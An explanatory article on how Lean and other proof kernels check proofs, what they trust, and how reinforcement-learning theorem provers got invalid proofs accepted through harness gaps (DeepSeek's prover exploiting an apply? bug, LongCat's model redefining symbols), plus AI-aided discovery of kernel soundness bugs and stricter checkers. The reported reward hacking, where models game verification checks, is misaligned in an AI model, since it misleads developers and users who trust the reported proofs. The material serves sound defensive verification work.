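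Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a small teaching system for arithmetic that shows how such a checker works. The certificate is a tree with one kind of node for each rule of the logic. Building a node proves nothing, so the checker starts at the top of the tree and compares each node with the statement it should prove. For an implication node, the statement must have the form "if *A* then *B*", and the tree below the node must prove *B* with *A* as an extra assumption. An induction node must contain proofs of both the zero case and the step from each number to the next.

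The system around the checker has to give it the right statement to check. A 2026 audit of a sister program, Lambda Lab, found that four defects together let it announce "QED" for Peirce's law, a formula that cannot be proved in constructive logic. Lambda Lab had treated its tactic engine's report of success as final. Peano Lab now keeps its own copy of the statement the user first entered, and announces QED only if the checker accepts the certificate for that statement. Its tests try to get around this safeguard by swapping in an easier goal or by presenting a proof that zero equals one that looks finished.

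A proof term takes up space, but anyone can store it, print it or send it to someone who uses a different checker. An LCF system saves that space but relies on the programming language to hide the theorem constructor. Neither design is automatically sound. Peano Lab notes that one incorrect rule breaks an LCF kernel, one incorrect check breaks a certificate checker, and inconsistent axioms defeat both.

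### Following one proof through Lean

The earlier proof that two odd numbers have an even sum goes through several stages before Lean accepts it. First, Lean's parser reads the text. The *elaborator* then translates it into the kernel's much plainer language, filling in everything the author left out, such as which kind of addition `+` means. The elaborator also runs `omega`, which has to prove the arithmetic. Simplified, the resulting proof term is:

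```lean
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm fun a ha =>
  Exists.elim hn fun b hb =>
  Exists.intro (a + b + 1) p
```

`Exists.elim` unpacks the evidence that a number is odd, and `Exists.intro` supplies the number whose double is *m* + *n*. `p` stands for the much longer term that `omega` produces.

The kernel now calculates from the types of this term's parts that `p` proves *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b* + 1), so the last line proves that some *k* satisfies *m* + *n* = 2*k*. The theorem's statement is `IsEven (m + n)`, so the kernel replaces `IsEven` with its definition and compares the two. They match, and the kernel adds the theorem to its *environment*, the collection of results that later proofs may use. It also makes some simpler checks, such as that no existing declaration has the same name.

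Suppose that a bug in `omega` had produced a proof of *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*) + 1 instead. The kernel would have calculated what the term really proves, found that it didn't fit, and rejected it. Bugs at other stages have other effects:

| Stage | A bug here could | A bug here could not |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing and elaborating the statement | produce a different statement from the one the author meant | make a proof fit a statement that it doesn't prove |
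| Elaborating the proof, including `omega` | fail on a true goal, run forever or produce a bad term | get a bad term past a sound kernel |
| Kernel | accept a proof of a false statement, or reject a good proof | fool a different kernel that doesn't share the bug |
| Display | show the wrong statement, or mark an unproved theorem as proved | change what the kernel accepted |

The second row assumes that the term goes through the kernel, but Bolan and colleagues note that Lean gives users some freedom to add declarations to the environment unchecked. A user can avoid relying on the running system by exporting the finished terms to a file and checking them with a separate program. The export tool doesn't have to be correct either. The external checker rejects a garbled proof, and it prints the statement it checked so that a person can notice if the export garbled it. This works only if the person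 reads the printout and the printing code is correct.

Untrusted code can even break the rules of the logic. The proof-finding library Aesop contains a group of data types that Lean's kernel would reject, so Aesop's developers marked them `unsafe`, which keeps them out of proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* cites this as a benefit of the design, because the developers could program as they wished and users can still export and check every proof that Aesop finds.

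### Why more search can't prove a false statement

The argument for trusting accepted proofs has three premises:

1. **The logic is sound.** Every statement that its rules can derive from the permitted axioms is true.
2. **The kernel implements the logic.** It accepts a proof term for a statement only if the term is a valid derivation of that statement.
3. **The reported verdict is the kernel's.** The software and hardware give the kernel the right statement and the whole term, and pass on its answer unchanged.

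The first premise implies that a false statement has no derivation. The second then implies that the kernel rejects every term submitted as a proof of it, and the third implies that the system reports a rejection. This holds whether a mathematician, a search program or a dishonest generator wrote the term.

A learned verifier's false acceptance rate can rise as training changes the generator, but under these three premises the kernel's rate is zero for any generator and any length of search.

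*Stateless HOL* (2011) makes this argument for HOL Light with a weaker first premise, that the logic is *consistent*, meaning that it can't prove a contradiction. The conclusion is also weaker, that the system can never prove the statement "false". A consistent logic could still prove other untrue statements, but consistency is enough for many claims. If the theorem about odd numbers were untrue, some pair of numbers would be a counterexample, and a short calculation inside the logic would confirm it. The logic would then prove both the theorem and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. The same reasoning works for any claim whose counterexamples a finite calculation could confirm.

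Nobody can prove the first premise without assuming something else. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory, combined with an assumption about very large infinite sets, are consistent. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore also be a major discovery in set theory.

The other two premises are about software and machines, and they are more likely to fail. Kernels have had soundness bugs, and the programs around them have let proofs bypass the check. A generator can "prove" a false statement only if one of the three premises fails, so training that rewards acceptance also rewards finding such a failure.

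### How small is a kernel?

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison puts the HOL Light kernel at about 400 lines of OCaml and considers a complete formal verification of it quite feasible. A set of programming notes titled *HOL Light* gives 396 lines for a 2016 version, excluding 128 blank lines and 148 lines of comments.

Checkers for Lean are much larger. Dvořák (2025) asked in *Trusted codebase size* how much code Lean users have to trust. In the discussion that followed, Floris van Doorn tentatively estimated 20,000 lines for the official kernel. Van Doorn explained that nobody had tried to make this kernel as small as possible and that its boundary with the rest of Lean isn't sharp. Where the boundary is drawn can change the count considerably. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* reports over 1,000 lines for the central file of a Lean checker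 written in Rust, and over 5,000 with the modules it imports.

| Checker | Lines of code | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Peano Lab | 234 | the checker, for arithmetic only |
| HOL Light | 396 | the kernel, without blank lines or comments |
| lean4lean and nanoda, independent checkers for Lean | 6,000–8,000 | the whole checker, including the code that prints results |
| Lean's official kernel | about 20,000 | the kernel's part of the Lean program, by a rough estimate |

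Part of the difference comes from the logics. HOL Light starts with essentially one built-in constant, equality, and builds most of the rest from it. Lean's kernel has to check definitions of new data types, compare expressions by computing with them, and keep track of a hierarchy of types. It also has built-in shortcuts for large numbers and text, which make it faster but add code to trust. None of the counts includes the compiler or runtime system that the checker depends on, which must also be trusted.

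According to Carneiro, who wrote lean4lean, Lean's creators originally wanted a smaller kernel than that of Rocq, a similar system, partly because of periodic reports of soundness problems in Rocq. Dvořák had the impression that Lean's core grew between Lean 3 and Lean 4 and that trust in it fell as a result.

Independent checkers compensate for some of this growth, because a false proof that exploits a kernel bug passes them all only if they share the same weakness. The Lean Language Reference lists four alternative kernels that now come with Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, had 36 entries in late November 2026, including variants of the same program. The entries are written in languages as different as Haskell, COBOL and TeX. The arena's largest test is Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The official kernel rechecked it in about 34 minutes of processor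 time, and the fastest entry took about one minute.

### Certificates outside mathematics

A *SAT solver* searches for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. If the solver finds values that work, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. If it reports that none exist, it can supply a refutation as a certificate. For example, the requirements "*x* or *y*", "not *x*, or *y*", and "not *y*" can't all be met. Whatever the value of *x*, the first two force *y* to be true, which contradicts the third. In a simple certificate format, each line follows in this way from two earlier lines or requirements, and the last line is a contradiction. The program that checks the certificate can be short even if the solver is very complicated.

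The certificate may be enormous. Paulson cites a result by Heule and Kullmann that every way of colouring the whole numbers with two colours leaves some solution of *a*² + *b*² = *c*² with all its numbers in one colour. The proof took up 200 terabytes. In the Equational Theories Project, custom programs turned the output of automatic provers into Lean proofs for the kernel to check.

*Proof-carrying code* applies the same idea to software from an untrusted source. The supplier provides a proof that the program is safe, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes such a system for Linux.

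Here, "kernel" can also mean the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has full control of the machine. The Linux kernel is far too large to serve as a proof kernel. In this system, a small proof checker runs inside it and does the job of Lean's proof kernel.

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel. A built-in analyser first checks that each one uses memory safely and always finishes, but it rejects some safe programs. One such program writes two records into a space of 800 bytes. The first record takes up *u* bytes, and the second starts at byte *u* and has at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. But the analyser keeps a separate range for each quantity. The start and the length each range from 0 to 800, so it calculates that the second record could reach byte 1,600.

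When such a program fails a safety check, a framework called BCF has the analyser write down the condition for a real violation. In the example, the condition is that *u* is between 0 and 800 and the second record ends after byte 800. A solver outside the Linux kernel then tries to refute this condition. Its refutation for the example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The central steps show that *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800 and that 800 is not greater than 800. If the checker inside the Linux kernel accepts the refutation, the analyser treats the safety check as passed. As long as the checker is sound, a faulty or hostile solver cannot endanger the machine.

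BCF's checker had only about 5,000 lines of C and 50 rules, but Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps the checker accepted whatever conclusion the certificate gave. Other bugs let it read or write outside its own memory. The researchers showed that an attacker could forge a certificate and get an unsafe program past a safety check.

They proved in Lean that their replacement, Keel, accepts a certificate only if the condition is impossible, that it uses memory safely, and that its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to input size. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted everything that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid certificates that BCF's had rejected. It rejected the forged ones and was 1.3 times as fast overall.

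Even with the proof, users of Keel must trust the analyser to write the right condition, the formal descriptions of computer arithmetic, C and the Linux functions that Keel calls, the tool that prints Keel as C code, and the C compiler. They must also trust Lean's kernel, which checked the proofs about Keel.

### What the kernel leaves to others

A kernel only accepts or rejects a proof, so it provides little training signal for a generator that rarely succeeds. If one attempt in 1,000 at a theorem is a complete proof, 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain no accepted proof, and the generator learns nothing from those groups. Information about which failed attempt came closest has to come from outside the kernel, for example from the goals a tactic left unproved, the elaborator's error messages or a learned verifier's score.

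Someone also has to write the argument in a formal language, and formal proofs can be extremely long. Paulson recalls that Whitehead and Russell needed hundreds of pages to get close to proving 1 + 1 = 2, and that the number 1, as the Bourbaki group of mathematicians defined it, expands to more than 4.5 trillion symbols. Better definitions and automatic tactics avoid such extreme lengths, but formalising a proof can still take considerable work. Contributors to the Equational Theories Project took several months to find and formalise the argument for its hardest result, and the final proof is just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

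The kernel checks only what is written in the formal language. Bolan and colleagues describe a script with a small indexing error that fills a project with spurious conjectures and misleads the people working on them. Lean would reject invalid proofs of those conjectures, but it couldn't stop the script from adding them. Similarly, a Lean proof about a program applies to the program as Lean's logic defines it. Anyone who runs the compiled version must also trust Lean's compiler to translate it correctly into C, a C compiler to translate that into machine code, and the machine that runs it.

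## How can an invalid proof pass without a flaw in the kernel?

A training run receives the kernel's verdict indirectly, through a harness that runs Lean on a file, reads the resulting messages and converts them into a reward. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), which describes a theorem-proving model from DeepSeek, a proof earns 1 if the harness reports it as correct and 0 if not. Each training round samples 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, so the harness assigns 8,192 rewards. Even when the kernel works perfectly, a harness can report success for a theorem that the kernel never received, for one whose meaning has changed, or for one that depends on an extra axiom.

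### A theorem that never reached the kernel

`apply?` is a Lean tactic that helps people while they are writing a proof by searching the library for results that fit the current goal. In a finished proof it has the same effect as the placeholder `sorry`, and Lean normally issues the same warning.

In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug could suppress the warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that `apply?` inserted the placeholder without recording an error. If a certain other error followed, Lean stopped processing the theorem before passing it to the kernel, so it never reached the step that would have produced the warning. Lean reported no problem, but it also hadn't added the theorem to its environment. The harness checked for reported problems but not whether the theorem existed.

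The smaller of DeepSeek's two provers, with 7 billion parameters, learned to use this bug. The first sign was a surprisingly good result on PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* reports that the small model solved 13 problems that the 671-billion-parameter model had failed to solve, raising the combined total from 49 to 62 out of 658. The small model often used certain library facts about the sizes of sets, and the report presented this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

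*LeanTree* (2025), a paper on a proof-search tool, identifies two of the published PutnamBench proofs as incorrect because they contain `apply?`. It suggests that only the small model had learned to exploit the tactic. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three invalid proofs, including one on miniF2F, a benchmark of school-level competition problems.

*LeanTree* now bans `apply?` unless a user asks for it. This is easy because no finished proof needs the tactic, but a ban may not be possible next time. In *A better Lean checker*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Jason Rute (2025) asks what would happen if a powerful tactic that real proofs depend on triggered the next bug. A reader of such a proof would have little chance of telling an exploit from good automation. Rute adds that people had thought a theorem could skip the kernel only if someone wrote special code before it.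 The DeepSeek case showed that ordinary tactics inside a proof could have the same effect.

### The same words with a different meaning

The LongCat team at the Chinese company Meituan ran into a different gap while training a 560-billion-parameter prover, described in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026). The harness checked that each file compiled and that the text of the target theorem was unchanged. The model could edit everything else in the file, because long proofs often need helper lemmas and extra definitions.

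But the meaning of a theorem depends on its context. If a file redefines a symbol in the statement, the same text states a different theorem, and the kernel may be right to accept a proof of it. Rute had demonstrated this ten months earlier with a two-line file whose theorem Lean displayed as 1 + 0 = 0. The file passed every official check Lean then offered.

Around update 80 of the LongCat training run, the share of accepted proofs shot up. The team investigated and sorted the model's tricks into nine patterns. Most of them worked because the harness didn't compare the rest of the file with the original problem. The team then wrote a program that parses both files and rejects changes that could alter the problem. They returned to update 80, continued training with the repaired reward, and tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

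| Proofs that pass | Faulty reward (update 100) | Repaired reward (update 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and the theorem-text check | 999 | 702 |
| Both of these and the new check | 286 | 499 |

Under the faulty reward, 713 of the 999 proofs that the old harness accepted (71%) were fake. After the repair, 203 of 702 (29%) were fake. The old harness already checked for one kind of tampering, changes to the theorem's text, but only four of the first model's 1,003 compiling proofs failed for that reason.

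After the repair, the number of valid proofs under the new check rose by 74%, even though the pass rate under the old checks fell from 97.6% to 68.6%. This helps to answer a question that Chris Bailey raised in Rute's thread after the DeepSeek case, about whether an exploit only makes the published results wrong or also makes the model worse. The two LongCat models had the same starting point and nearly the same amount of further training, and the one with the faulty reward wrote far fewer valid proofs.

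The 203 remaining failures have at least two possible explanations. The model resumed training from a checkpoint where the surge had already begun, so it had only 16 updates to unlearn its tricks. The new check may also reject some harmless edits, which this comparison would count as fakes.

### What an axiom audit found

Each `sorry` introduces an axiom called `sorryAx`, which asserts whatever the proof still needs. A harness that searches the text of a proof for the word `sorry` will miss a placeholder that a tactic inserted. The harness would find that placeholder by having Lean list the axioms the finished theorem depends on.

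Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, did this for every proof that compiled in their experiments, which covered three provers and four benchmarks. They were comparing plain sampling of complete proofs with a tree search, and their harness had relied on compilation and a text scan. The audit found invalid proofs from only one prover on one benchmark, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench:

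| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Removed | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Tree search produced more invalid proofs than plain sampling, but it also produced more valid ones. The invalid share was similar throughout, at 31% and 44% for plain sampling and 41% and 43% for tree search. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher count of invalid proofs to the search procedure. Each row comes from a single run over 659 problems, so small differences between these shares mean little.

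Raising the budget for plain sampling from 32 to 128 attempts appears to add five solutions, but the audit reduces that gain to one.

These experiments used Lean 4.15.0, which predates the fix for the `apply?` bug. The LongCat team's Lean server also ran version 4.15. Researchers often stay on an old version because benchmark files stop compiling as Lean and its library change, so fixes reach them late. The tendency to exploit the bug also remains in the weights of a model that anyone can download. DeepSeek appears to have eventually acknowledged the exploit, since Vamshi and Yang credit the company's own report with documenting it.

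An audit of a theorem's axioms can miss two problems. Lean can't list the axioms of a theorem that it dropped, so the harness must also count a missing theorem as a failure. The list of axioms can also look ordinary when the symbols in the theorem have changed meaning.

### Letting compiled code do the proof

Some proofs require a long calculation, such as checking that a particular large number is prime. The kernel can do the calculation itself by unfolding definitions, but this may be very slow. In *compiled evaluation*, also called native evaluation, Lean translates the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the calculation.

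This adds the compiler to the trusted base, along with many hand-written shortcuts, because Lean's libraries can make the compiler replace a function's logical definition with a faster version. Nothing guarantees that the two agree. In Rute's thread, Niels Voss estimated that there were hundreds of these replacements and thought it very unlikely that all of them were correct.

The security company Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), found a pair that disagreed. The function in question cuts a piece out of a text. For one extreme input, its logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the piece was empty, and compiled evaluation could prove that it wasn't. Anything follows from a contradiction, and Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's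 Last Theorem in a few lines. (Anthropic's genuine formalisation takes 13 million.)

The kernel had no bug. Lean's editor showed its usual success marks beside the theorem, but the list of axioms included one that compiled evaluation had added. The flaw affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the flaw about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement five days after the report.

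The Lean Language Reference describes specific uses of compiled evaluation, inside tactics written in good faith, as generally trustworthy because the additional code to trust is fixed and people have vetted it. The risk comes from letting an untrusted author choose what to compile. Since version 4.29.0, the relevant tactics have added a separate axiom for every compiled calculation, so a reader can see each one in the proof's list of axioms. External checkers can't repeat the calculations because they don't have Lean's compiler.

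Proofs can also rely on the compiler unnecessarily. One example proof sketch in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses compiled evaluation to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24, which the kernel could easily have checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that evaluation harnesses forbid compiled evaluation or carefully restrict it.

### Lean's ladder of checks

The Lean Language Reference sets out four checks of increasing strictness. Its current edition describes them as follows:

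| Check | What it rules out | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem; honest bugs in tactics | The authors of all imported files, including any axioms or placeholders they left in |
| List of axioms | Placeholders and unexpected axioms anywhere in the proof's dependencies | The honesty of those authors |
| Replay with lean4checker | Theorems that code added without the kernel's approval; bugs in how Lean keeps track of approved theorems | The format of the stored files, the meaning of the statement, and the safety of building the project |
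| Comparator | A changed statement, forbidden axioms, and hostile code that runs during the build | The separately written statement, the sandbox, comparator itself, Lean's logic, and at least one kernel |

**Editor marks** appear once the kernel accepts a proof using the definitions, theorems and axioms available in the file. They appear even if an imported theorem depends on `sorry`, and they appeared for the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

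**Listing the axioms** a proof uses exposes both problems. A normal proof uses at most three: that logically equivalent statements are equal, that related elements become equal when a construction groups them together, and that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection. But the command that prints the list is part of Lean's user interface, and Rute argues that a final check shouldn't depend on it. Voss points out that code in an untrusted file can even change what the command does.

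**Replay** avoids relying on the running session. The program lean4checker reads the theorems and proofs that Lean stored when it built the project, and sends them all through the kernel again. This catches an invalid theorem that some code added to the environment without a kernel check. Rute disputed the claim, made by many people, that replay would have prevented the DeepSeek case, because lean4checker isn't given the theorem the file was supposed to prove and so has nothing to reject if that theorem is missing. Lean files can also run arbitrary code during the build, and replay can't undo harm that untrusted code did then.

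**Comparator** takes its trusted statement from a *challenge* file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The untrusted author submits a second file with the same theorem and a full proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach, and exports the proof terms in a simple format. Outside the sandbox, it then checks that

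- the statement and every definition it depends on match the challenge exactly
- the kernel accepts the proof
- the proof uses only permitted axioms.

The configuration example on Reservoir, Lean's package index, names the theorems to look for and the three permitted axioms. A submission that redefines a symbol or lacks the theorem fails the first test. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless give the `apply?` bug as an example of what comparator doesn't address. This is hard to reconcile with the manual, since a theorem that never entered the environment can't match the one in the challenge.

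For proofs that may be malicious, the manual recommends comparator's `--paranoid` option, which runs several independently written kernels. This option is recent. When an earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference appeared, comparator used only the official kernel.

Even with this option, users have to follow the rules for running comparator. In December 2025, users of the community forum Lean Zulip (2025) discussed two rules that people found inconvenient: the sandbox needed Linux, and nobody was supposed to have compiled the submission beforehand. Rute thought comparator would still be the best checker available if someone broke the second rule, because exploiting the lapse would take skills beyond the AI of the time. That judgement quickly became dated, as Trail of Bits found the text-function bug less than a year later while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

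Comparator is designed with capable attackers in mind. Before its release, one of its developers wrote on Lean Zulip that it also blocks some attacks that were "only a theoretical possibility so far".

### Strict checking in practice

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) presents a benchmark of 492 open mathematical conjectures. The models tested worked as agents that could run any command on their own machine, so they could have altered Lean, its library or the problem file. To keep such changes from affecting the check, the benchmark uses three isolated containers without network access. The agent works in the first, and only the text of its proof leaves. In the second, a clean copy of Lean compiles the text. In the third, a checker called SafeVerify compares the result with the benchmark's own copy of the statement, replays the proof through the kernel and inspects its axioms. The trusted base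 then consists of the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation of the containers.

Two strict checkers can disagree. SafeVerify accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 conjectures, but when Adamczewski rechecked the model's submissions with comparator, the total was 144. Comparator didn't confirm the solutions to five conjectures, all of which had an unusual defect in their formal statements. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. Future versions of the benchmark will use comparator.

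Stricter checking takes more time, and a training run has many more proofs to check than a benchmark. The service described in Axiom Math's *verify proof* gives up some security to handle large volumes. It assumes that the Lean environment behaves correctly, which a "sufficiently creative adversary" could exploit, and Axiom Math refers users with untrusted code to slower tools. In Rute's thread, Bailey argued that replaying everything is unsuitable inside a training loop. The official kernel takes 34 minutes to recheck Lean's mathematical library, so doing this for each of the 8,192 proofs in one of DeepSeek's training rounds would take more than six months of processor time.

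Developers can avoid most of this overhead. lean4checker can recheck only the new files and treat a trusted library as correct. A harness can also run a fast check first and the strict one only on proofs that pass, since only those could receive an undeserved reward. If developers use a weak check during training and a strict one only for the published results, the scores will be right, but the model may still have learned to exploit the weak one's flaws.

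### How this differs from fooling a learned verifier

The LongCat model's pass rate rose much as the reward does when a generator exploits a PRM, but developers can screen out invalid proofs more easily than they can correct a PRM. The LongCat team could inspect the accepted files, identify the problem and write a program to reject them. Vamshi and Yang could sort every compiled proof by whether it depended on `sorryAx`, without choosing a threshold. Developers can't find a line of code that makes a PRM give "Happy Birthday." a high score, and retraining the PRM to reject that response may also change its scores for many others.

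Some repairs to a harness block more than the trick that prompted them. Requiring the finished theorem to match a separately written statement stops every trick that omits or changes the theorem, including those nobody has discovered yet, whereas banning `apply?` stops one known trick. A learned verifier has no similar requirement to enforce, because its own judgement of the reasoning is in doubt.

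While a defect in a harness lasts, though, it can do more harm than a typical error in a learned verifier, because exploiting it works every time and often on any theorem. Even a rare exploit can earn reward. If a model produces one once in 10,000 attempts and the harness always accepts it, a round of 8,192 attempts yields about 0.8 undeserved rewards on average.

SafeVerify's developer, who posts as GasStationManager, also concluded in Rute's thread that a model with enough exploration is likely to find any flaw in the checker and will then use it to increase its reward. The developer worried most about an exploit that nobody catches before deployment. A model could then supply a "proof" that its program does one thing when it does another, and users would trust the program and run it.

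## How reliable are the kernels themselves?

Even the strictest harness reports the kernel's verdict, whether or not it is correct. A *soundness bug* lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is often enough to prove any statement, so people who look for soundness bugs in Lean try to prove `False`, which has no valid proof.

In 2026, researchers began using AI models for this search. One researcher, working with Claude Opus 4.6, found seven soundness bugs in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. An unsuccessful search is evidence only against flaws the searcher could have found, and later that year people using newer models found several flaws in Lean.

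The first fix came on 22 July. According to the release notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found the flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaw let a malicious *metaprogram*, a program that runs inside Lean while it processes a file, make the kernel accept any theorem. But the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The flaw didn't affect comparator, the strict tool for checking proofs that may be malicious.

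### The Collatz "disproof"

The next flaw did affect comparator, and came to light through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, according to Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

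The bug was in the kernel's handling of *nested* data types, where the type being defined appears inside another type. Here is a harmless example:

```lean
inductive Box (tag : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | mk : α → Box tag α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Box 7 Tree → Tree
```

A `Box` holds one object and has a number as its tag. A `Tree` is either a leaf or a node that holds a box tagged 7 with another tree inside. To check the definition of `Tree`, the kernel generates an auxiliary type that stands for `Box 7 Tree`. The tag is a *phantom* parameter, which means it isn't among the things a box holds, so the auxiliary type doesn't contain the 7. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but never checked the 7.

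An attacker could put an expression there that wasn't a number and use it to prove `False`. Ordinary Lean source code can't do this, because Lean checks the 7 before the definition reaches the kernel. The attacker needs a metaprogram that sends the definition to the kernel directly.

Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked projections. A *projection* is an expression that takes one field out of a structure, and it includes the name of the structure's type, which nanoda didn't verify. Kumar's file passed both checkers because the position that Lean's kernel never inspected contained an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted.

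Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report. The newest nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

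The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026) advise anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. Before the nanoda fix, someone who knew about both bugs could have made comparator accept a false theorem, even with nanoda as a second checker.

### Three more routes to `False`

The next release, Lean 4.33.0, fixed more soundness bugs in the kernel. On 14 September, version 4.34.0 fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, two in the kernel and one in the runtime system beneath it. Lean (2026) credits all three reports to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models.

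The first flaw was in how the kernel stored its results. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. Its test never confirms a false equality but misses some true ones, so it may confirm that *A* = *B* and *B* = *C* but not that *A* = *C*. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after confirming the first two equalities it would also confirm the third.

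The kernel was correct to confirm *A* = *C*, but it would not have done so if it had checked that equation first. A crafted file exploited this inconsistency to make the kernel build a faulty *recursor*, the rule for reasoning about a data type and computing with it. For the natural numbers, the recursor provides proof by induction. The faulty recursor's type disagreed with its rule for computing, which made `False` provable. The kernel now stores only the result of each exact comparison.

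The second flaw allowed data to be extracted from some proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. One proof that an even number exists might contain the number 4, and another might contain 6. If users could extract these numbers, they could prove that 4 = 6. The kernel therefore blocks extraction from proofs, which requires it to determine whether a value is a proof. For certain crafted expressions, it couldn't determine this. It should have rejected the file, but it treated the value as ordinary data and allowed the extraction. Another part of the kernel contained a copy of the faulty check and needed the same fix.

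The third flaw was in how Lean's runtime manages memory. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so a file that created enough references could make it overflow and give a wrong count. The runtime could then free memory that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to produce a proof of `False`. If an object's counter overflows, Lean now never frees that object's memory.

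The same release added checks against flaws that nobody had found yet. For example, the kernel used to accept the recursors it generated without checking them. It now checks their types and confirms that each computation rule gives a result of the right type.

All three September flaws require a deliberately constructed input, so they are very unlikely to have affected proofs written in good faith. Users can recheck old proofs with a repaired kernel, but that can't undo a training run that rewarded false proofs.

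### What does a second kernel add?

Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept one in 1,000 invalid proofs that people write by accident (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, both kernels accept only one such proof in a million.

This protection is much weaker when the kernels share causes of error. Two programmers may misread the same rule, or one may copy the other's method. If a tenth of each kernel's wrong acceptances come from errors that make the other accept the same proofs, both kernels accept at least one in 10,000 invalid proofs. That is a hundred times the rate for independent errors, and a third kernel with the same weakness wouldn't lower it.

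These rates matter much less against an optimiser, which only has to find one file that passes every checker. If finding a flaw in one kernel takes 1,000 hours of searching, finding a flaw in each of two kernels takes about 2,000 hours, because the search times add rather than multiply.

The attacker then has to combine the two flaws. Putting one exploit after the other in the same file doesn't work, because each kernel rejects the exploit meant for the other. Kumar's file passed both kernels by hiding one exploit in the place that the other kernel skipped. Some pairs of flaws may not combine this way, so a second kernel makes an attack harder even if it has flaws of its own.

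A shared flaw saves the attacker this work. The table shows which of three checkers had each flaw:

| Flaw | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter (July) | yes | no, but it had an unrelated bug | yes |
| Grouped equalities (September) | yes | no, it caught both known exploits | not reported |
| Data extracted from a proof (September) | yes | yes | believed not |
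| Overflowing reference count (September) | yes | no | probably, since it runs on Lean's runtime |

None of these flaws is known to have affected all three checkers, but the third flaw let a false proof pass both the official kernel and nanoda without a second bug.

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. The September flaw is evidence against relying on one extra checker, even an up-to-date one. The table also shows that the best second checker depends on the flaw. Lean4lean would not have helped against the phantom parameter, but it was probably the only one of the three that would have stopped the extraction of data from a proof.

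### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena on Lean Zulip in early 2026, when it had five checkers. By late November it was testing 36 entries on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. It ranks entries by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed.

Eleven entries, including version 4.35.0 of the official kernel, handled all 247 proofs correctly. Nanoda accepted no invalid proofs and declined to process two valid ones, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*. Nine entries each accepted between one and six invalid proofs.

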